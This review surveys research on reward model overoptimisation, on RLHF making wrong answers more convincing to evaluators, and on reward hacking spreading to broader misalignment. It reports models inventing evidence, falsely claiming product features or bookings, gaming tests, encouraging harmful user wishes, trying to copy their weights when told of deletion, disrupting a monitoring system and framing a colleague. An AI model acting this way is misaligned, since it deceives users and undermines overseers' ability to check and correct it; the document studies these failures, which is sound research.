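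The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, and one based on √M accounted for 80.3%. The data for that proxy therefore establish that returns diminish quickly, but not the exact formula. On the fitted √(log M) curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

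The fit was slightly worse, at about 95–96%, when the researchers added enough randomness to change a third of the labels. They obtained all these results by selecting or reweighting answers that an existing model had written. They trained no policy, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for PPO.

### Direct methods, conversations and repeated rounds

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. OpenAI's GPT-4 served as the gold model by judging whether each summary was better than one from the dataset.

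With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under weak KL constraints, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot explain the fall. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N curve.

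The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, and the largest was the most resistant. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference, because in direct methods the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Experiments with conversations show the same rise and fall. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy exchanged messages with a simulated patient for up to four replies, and a reward model scored each reply. Performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy exploited the same patterns as when trained on single replies.

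Gao and colleagues calculated that, with repeated retraining of the reward model, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to three would help as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, with improvements levelling off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

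That result fits the calculation better than it fits the prediction in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy and evaluator will converge on shared blind spots. But the test could not reveal blind spots that the gold model also shared.

### Mistakes the gold model shares

InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors' comparisons, and nothing in its training could correct a mistake that most of them made. A gold model trained on hurried evaluators' comparisons would score the persuasive wrong answer about the long story above the right one, and the experiment would count a shift towards the wrong answer as progress. The design measures the prediction gap but not the judgement gap. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

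The design may also understate the prediction gap. In the original experiments, the gold model and all the proxies were versions of GPT-3, and similar models may make the same errors on unusual answers. If both score those answers too high, the gold score starts to fall later than true quality does. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model built on Llama and proxies built on Qwen, two separate families of open models, which makes shared errors less likely but still possible.

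Developers also can't guarantee a judge's preferences by writing them down. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model with a visible weight for each named behaviour was then trained on these choices, and it learned a positive weight for sycophancy. A gold model with the same preference would have counted more sycophancy as better quality.

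Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves they fitted in 2022 might break down for policies that could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They thought their own policies were too weak to do this.

### What reward models overvalue

The gold score can show that a policy has started to exploit its proxy, but not which features it exploits. Researchers usually identify those features by changing one feature of an answer and measuring how the proxy's score changes.

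Length is the best-known case. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a mild tendency for preferred answers to be longer can become a strong correlation between length and reward in the trained model. Developers have tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct solutions of about 170 words, padded versions of about 480 words, and wrong solutions of about 180 words. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct solution higher when padding made it longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

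When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge. Training a language model on these scores would remove expressions of doubt from both right and wrong answers, so readers would lose a sign of which answers to check.

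The same tests showed a bias towards agreeing with users, which Shapira and colleagues had also found. They also showed two less familiar biases, in which scores depended on the order of the answer options and on how closely the writing resembled the style of particular language models.

The evidence on formatting is more anecdotal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists Markdown, emojis and stock phrases among the features that policies exploit. It also describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, its reward rose, and training collapsed. This is a single case with no measured effect size, but it shows how a habit that is harmless in one answer can ruin a model when training makes it appear in every answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable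 RLHF* (2025) gives similar examples, including needlessly cautious refusals and rambling answers about Christmas and cacti.

A good benchmark result does not rule out such biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a search in which one language model examines answers and their scores and suggests features that may raise the score. The researchers measure each suspected bias, and a second language model proposes variations on the most promising ones. The search found previously unknown biases in a reward model that topped RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

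### When the policy supplies the comparisons

In ordinary preference training, many of the answers that people compare come from the model about to be trained. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies how a model's existing habits can enter its reward this way. Suppose a model tends to mention a brand in its careful answers but not in its careless ones. Annotators choose the careful answers without recording why, so the reward model may learn to reward mentions of the brand as well as care. Training would then make those mentions more common. Despite its name, alignment tampering doesn't require the model to know that it is in training.

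For their main test, the researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained a common phrase, about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting comparisons, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

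Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with the word higher in 77% of such pairs, and by about 0.6 points on average across all pairs. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, exponential tilting would multiply the odds of the version with the word by about 400.

The table gives the share of answers containing the word before and after optimisation. For best-of-N sampling, N rises from 1 to 16.

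| Starting model | Optimisation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers mention AI, on prompts with the phrase | PPO or DPO | 19% | about 100% |
| The same model | Best-of-N | 20% | 60% |
| Good answers mention AI, on all prompts | Best-of-N | 45% | 97% |
| Answers that mention AI are only slightly better | Best-of-N | 11% | 33% |
| Answers that mention AI are no better | Best-of-N | – | no increase |
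| Ordinary Qwen3-4B, with the biased comparisons | PPO | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, with the biased comparisons | PPO | 11% | 15% |

The last two rows separate the effect of the reward model's bias from that of the policy's tendencies. These policies had no built-in link between the word and quality, but their reward models were trained on the first model's comparisons. The word still became more common, though by much less. In another test, having 5% of the comparisons favour the word was enough to make it more common.

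The habit can also spread when the reward model is not at fault. Hahm and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling with four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. The word still became more common because the better answers contained it. The covariance formula predicts this even when the trait itself receives no reward. Hahm and colleagues found the same growth under best-of-N sampling for nine more worrying habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and Coca-Cola, and statements favouring the model's own survival.

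Repeated rounds of training helped only slowly. The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and was held back substantially only in the fifth. By then nearly all the new answers contained it, so the new comparisons no longer paired answers with the word and answers without it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers themselves built the link between habit and quality into the model. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces links strong enough to matter. Length is a plausible natural case because, as Gao and colleagues point out, informative answers may be both longer and better.

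## Experiments on whether preference training misleads people

Measuring the judgement gap requires questions with known answers, and people who judge a model's answers without knowing the correct ones. Experiments with a gold reward model leave this gap out. Wen and colleagues ran a widely cited experiment of this kind in 2024, with 150 hours of human evaluation. Their main finding was that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, but other researchers have since disputed how far this applies to RLHF as developers normally practise it.

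### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check its output. There were 34 tests per problem on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

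The reading policy was Llama-2-7B and the programming policy was Deepseek-Coder-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both on examples and then trained them with PPO against one of three proxy rewards:

- **A task-specific reward model for reading.** It learned from people's verdicts on about 8,500 answers with arguments. These people had no time limit.
- **A general reward model for reading.** It learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better answer.
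- **Two simple tests for programming.** There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming reward imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward, 0.63 with each other, and only 0.49 with actual correctness.

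Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who did badly in a trial phase, for instance by agreeing blindly with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on answers from before and after RLHF. Evaluators did not know which version had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

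### Approval without correctness

The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right. If evaluators judge 100 answers from a model before training and 100 after, and half of each set is right, the rate for each set is the share of its 50 wrong answers that they accept.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
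|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 55 of 100 |
| After training | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 67 of 100 |

The false positive rate rises from 40% (20 of 50) to 64% (32 of 50). A developer who sees only the approval figures would conclude that the model had improved by 12 points, although it is right as often as before. Someone who relies on the approved answers is worse off, because 48% of them (32 of 67) are now wrong, up from 36% (20 of 55).

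The real results followed this pattern. Correctness barely changed under any of the three rewards, while approval and the false positive rate both rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
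| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot come from the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions. They chose their sample to include many of these questions, roughly 100 for each comparison, which is enough to establish a large increase but not to measure its size precisely.

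Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, more of them judged wrong answers correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that a program may still contain a bug they haven't found.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the starting model's inventions were easier to dismiss because some were nonsense or irrelevant to its answer. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. In other cases the trained model quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so evaluators who checked the quotation would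 still have been misled. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model contradicted itself less, and the faults in its reasoning were harder to see.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the evaluators' three to five tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair, only the trained model's program got past the evaluator, although it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

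### Was the reward responsible?

A drop in effort does not explain the results. Evaluators on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The increase in errors was also too widespread to be due to a few gullible people. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% (nine out of ten people) on programming, where the result is only just statistically significant.

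Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the proxies. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the proxies caused most of the increase in false positives seen with them.

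Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. An earlier probe had detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe's AUROC was 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance. Wen's team tried to improve the probe with a small neural network and a search over its settings, but on their RLHF-trained model it did little better than chance.

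One possible explanation is that a sleeper agent was trained to switch between good and bad code, so it has to represent internally which one it is writing. A model that writes a wrong program because it can't write a correct one may have no such signal for a probe to find. Even if this explanation is wrong, a detector's success at catching planted flaws is weak evidence that it will catch flaws that arise through ordinary training.

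### The missing stories

The most serious criticism concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the experiment's code when they set out to build on it (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they did not in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models never saw the stories, and scored each answer and its argument using only the question and the two options.

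A policy in this position usually cannot find the right answer, and its reward model cannot identify one. Training can therefore improve little besides how plausible the argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, which required a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B, that can read longer texts. They also made the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Because it did not fall, they say that reward hacking had already disappeared. But a rising proxy reward with flat accuracy still fits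 the definition of reward hacking used here, and it is the pattern that Wen and colleagues reported.

No people judged the answers in these reruns, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors became more convincing. If the false positive rate rose from 41% to 65%, as in the original experiment, evaluators would have approved a wrong answer in about 21% of all cases before training (51% wrong × 41% approved) and about 18% after (28% wrong × 65% approved). People would accept slightly fewer errors overall, though each error would be harder to catch. The net effect of RLHF on users therefore depends on how much it improves correctness, which the original set-up gave it little chance to do.

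Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed supervision was part of the design. Withholding the story from the reward model simulated real evaluators, who cannot check a long text in a few minutes. They added that common open-source training software also shortens inputs, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones, and that judges in the earlier study that inspired the design had help, including a tool that verified quotations.

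The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since developers collect judgments from people who can't check the facts. It is weaker for the policy, because shortening its stories usually removed the information it needed to answer correctly. The reading results are evidence that training can make unsupported answers persuasive when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts. They provide little evidence about how often this happens when the policy has the facts.

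This criticism applies less to the programming results. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming reward came from two automatic tests chosen to resemble human checking, not from a learned preference. Both tasks used small models that are now old. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or compare evaluators of different ability.

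### A shop assistant that has the facts

A second set of experiments put the facts in the model's prompt. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The customer cannot see the products' features and must ask the assistant, whose prompt lists them but may leave some unspecified. A purchase scores −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

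The training data came from another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. The team trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, using a reward model fitted to these choices, and Llama-3-8B with DPO on the choices themselves. In the PPO run, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero, meaning the customers would have done better to buy nothing.

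The researchers then had 200 people shop with the DPO-trained model or an alternative version. Those who used the model trained on immediate ratings rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average after making their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and the average rating fell to 2.65. The average value of their decisions was −0.16, and 64% regretted their purchase, as measured by whether they chose to return it. Their first ratings did not detectably correlate with how well they had done. This study included no untrained model, so on its own it can't show how much of the harm came from training.

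Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The researchers varied the information available to the assistant about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer requested, and recorded how often the assistant told the customer that it did. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

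| What the prompt showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, unlike in the reading experiment, the model's prompt included the information that the claim was false. After training, the model made the claim anyway about two times in three.

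To separate confusion from indifference, the researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about each product and used the probability it gave to an answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement, $y$ is 1 if it tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between them across many statements. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it presents the first two as true and the others as false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also presents the third as true, the index rises to 0.35. Claims unrelated to belief give an index of 1. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would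 still depend on its beliefs, but the correlation would be negative.

After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. The model's claims matched its multiple-choice answers less closely, and the researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth about the products, rather than much more confused about them. This conclusion assumes that multiple-choice probabilities are a good measure of what a model represents as true, which is uncertain. Still, the result is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can weaken the link between a model's information and its statements.

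The team also counted subtler ways of misleading customers, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Paltering became more common in the shop, and the average loss in purchase value associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89. On two broader sets of prompts, all four misleading behaviors the team measured also increased, but by less than 10% each.

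These counts are less reliable than the figures in the table because a language model made the judgements and people rarely agree on them. In checks with 1,200 and 300 participants, agreement on what counts as paltering or empty rhetoric was close to chance. The model matched the majority verdict 70–90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed.

### Training on users' own feedback

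Developers can also collect preferences more cheaply from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model directly on this feedback. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by language models, and training made conversations like the best-rated ones more likely and conversations like the worst-rated ones less likely. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and used KTO, a method that needs only good and bad examples, not paired comparisons.

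| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | Report a successful booking, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user takes the step and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers |
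| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The team found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Real users would not all reward harmful advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It distinguished them by their background descriptions, which presented the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Exponential tilting helps to explain why so few users are enough. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if the prompt contains a clue about the user, the optimal policy for prompts from susceptible users does not depend on how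 rare they are. Their rarity only reduces the number of training examples.

Training on ratings from paid annotators gives a model less opportunity to adapt its behavior to individual people. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they write may reveal something about them.

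The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming false bookings to talking users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and did not change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

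The model's intent is unclear from its written reasoning. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers' prompts determined what those users rewarded. The researchers describe the risky-advice setting in particular as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a model will learn if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so.

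### Help for evaluators

*RLHS* also tested a remedy in the shop experiment, which was to delay the rating until the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement. An immediate rating depends on the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the assistant can inflate, while a delayed rating depends on the actual outcome, which the assistant's claims cannot change. A language model can simulate the outcome, as long as the simulation does not treat the assistant's claims as evidence about the product.

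People who shopped with the model trained this way started out about as satisfied as those who used the other version, and stayed satisfied.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that better-informed evaluation produces a less misleading model. But a shop is an easy case, because whether a purchase was good depends on a single fact. The effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture them.

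Other aids would help evaluators check the answer itself. A tool that verifies quotations would catch the invented statistics about open-access journals, but not a real line quoted out of context. A second model could critique the answer by pointing out errors, or two models could debate opposing answers in front of a judge. A 2022 study found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, but a 2023 study, also on reading questions, found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts.

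Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested aids such as critiques and debates on subtle, misleading errors, although they cite one study of critiques that did. They gave their own evaluators no such aid, so their experiment does not show whether one would have lowered the false positive rate. A preference-trained critic might also learn to write convincing but wrong criticism. A fair test would therefore have to count how often the aid leads evaluators to reject right answers, as well as how often it helps them catch wrong ones.

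## Experiments on whether reward hacking spreads to other unsafe behaviour

The shop assistant invented product features on the same task where such claims had earned it good ratings. A model that learns to exploit its reward might also misbehave on tasks unrelated to its training. If so, removing the original exploit would not be enough to make the model safe. Most experiments on this question use automatic tests or graders as the reward, rather than learned preferences.

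In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on sycophancy and other easy exploits, then tested whether the models would tamper with the reward itself. The models rarely did, but this is only partly reassuring, because optimisation can make a rare behaviour common once it earns reward. Tampering is also a way of raising a score, so the experiment is weak evidence about harm unrelated to scores.

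### Harmless cheating as training data

Researchers already knew that narrow training can have broad effects. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes expressed a wish to rule over people, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. But insecure code is harmful in itself, and developers are unlikely to train on it deliberately. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on harmless cheating has the same effect.

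Their dataset contains 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each, the user asks for something and explains how they will judge the result, for instance by checking whether the email contains polite phrases or the function passes a few unit tests. The assistant replies with poor work that does well on that measure. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a filter based on the same model removed those with harmful or dishonest answers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models to imitate the replies, and trained control models on examples without reward hacking.

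The models learned to exploit measures that were not in the dataset. Offered a choice of human graders, they preferred less knowledgeable ones, and when they could write their own reward function, they made it give the maximum score. In a chess environment where cheating required finding and altering the program that ran the game, the trained model tried to hack 94% of games without being prompted. However, when the researchers told models to hack, the success rate fell from 27% before training to 8% after. The control model had a similar problem, which suggests that training on single replies had damaged the models' ability to carry out long tasks.

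GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways that no user in the dataset had rewarded. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to copy its weights when told that it would be deleted. GPT-4o scored answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. By this measure, the reward-hacking models generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but they were more likely to try to copy their weights.

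GPT-4.1 developed emergent misalignment when trained on the full range of examples, including the overoptimised poetry, but not when trained only on the coding examples. The effect persisted when the researchers heavily diluted the hacks with ordinary dialogues. However, the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so they copied cheating that someone else had written and never received a reward for it. The experiment therefore does not establish that a model which discovers a hack for itself will change in the same way.

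### Hacks learned through reinforcement learning

Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack its production coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check whether this result depended on Anthropic's own models and training methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

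Researchers trained four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family, on difficult programming problems. A program earned the main reward by passing the tests, and the researchers left three ways to pass without solving the problem. A program could make every comparison return equal, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report.

Models rarely find such hacks on their own, so the researchers told them about the hacks in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described the hacks, and its instructions did not mention them. All four models learned to hack in the prompted version under most settings, but only the Olmo models did in the document version.

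The table gives the share of responses that a strict AI judge counted as misaligned on four tests. In the monitoring test, the model works for a company that is about to introduce a system to monitor it, and may try to disrupt that system. In the framing test, it can falsely accuse a colleague of breaking a rule for its own benefit. The prompted rows cover some of the most misaligned runs of that version, while the document rows cover all the runs that learned to hack.

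| Model and version | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupts monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
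| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour occurred in the last two tests, where the model had to act in a scenario. Answers to questions stayed mostly benign. The two runs of Olmo 7B on documents differed only in their random seed, yet the model framed the colleague 65% of the time in one and 39% in the other, so a single run does not reliably show the size of the effect.

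Each model should be compared with one that went through the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. In the document version, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned overall than its comparison model. The overall increase was less certain for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned, but the increase on the framing test was significant. GPT-OSS 120B changed very little in the prompted version, and its overall misalignment fell when the researchers accidentally combined documents with prompts.

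Golechha and colleagues also found that the original study's graders, designed for Claude, gave false alarms on smaller models. The graders marked garbled text as strategic reasoning and counted deflections such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The team replaced them with the single strict judge and dropped two of the six original tests. Some of the difference between their modest rates and Anthropic's result may therefore come from how each team measured misalignment.

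With a KL penalty of 0.02, models often wrote reasoning that tried to solve the problem honestly, then submitted a hack anyway. Without the penalty, their reasoning discussed the hack more openly, and the researchers saw more emergent misalignment. The researchers do not claim to have established either pattern, and Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 18% of cases both with and without the penalty. If the effect on reasoning is real, a penalty meant to limit overoptimisation could make hacking harder to notice.

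There is also evidence that learning one exploit makes others easier to learn. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study that used reinforcement learning to train models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model reported whether its own answers were right, and audits were so rare that it learned to claim success every time. In another, it could edit the field that held its score. Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at others or discovered them faster. A plausible explanation is that the models had picked up a general habit of looking for whatever determines their score. This is a smaller step than moving from a rigged test to framing a colleague.

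### Seeking reward and hacking it

A reward-seeking model chooses its actions by what it believes its grader rewards. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The program that steered its boat in circles was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of one. A model that considers faking its test results, predicts that a grader would catch it and solves the problem properly is seeking reward without hacking it. That model behaves as its developers wanted, but it might behave differently if it thought nobody was checking.

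For this reason, reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that cares about the developers' aims give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

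1. They picked a harmless choice of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
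4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The preferences were put into documents to avoid a problem with prompts. When a prompt stated outright that a grader and a user disagreed, one model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that. The documents also had to describe a party with the opposing preference, because in pilot experiments, models that learned about only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. A shift towards the grader's style could then have been an attempt to please users.

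The main measure is a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ is how often it does so when the preferences are swapped. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preferences more often than the other party's. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of GPT-OSS 120B to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

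They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

One experiment involved honesty instead of style. The model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then received a task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

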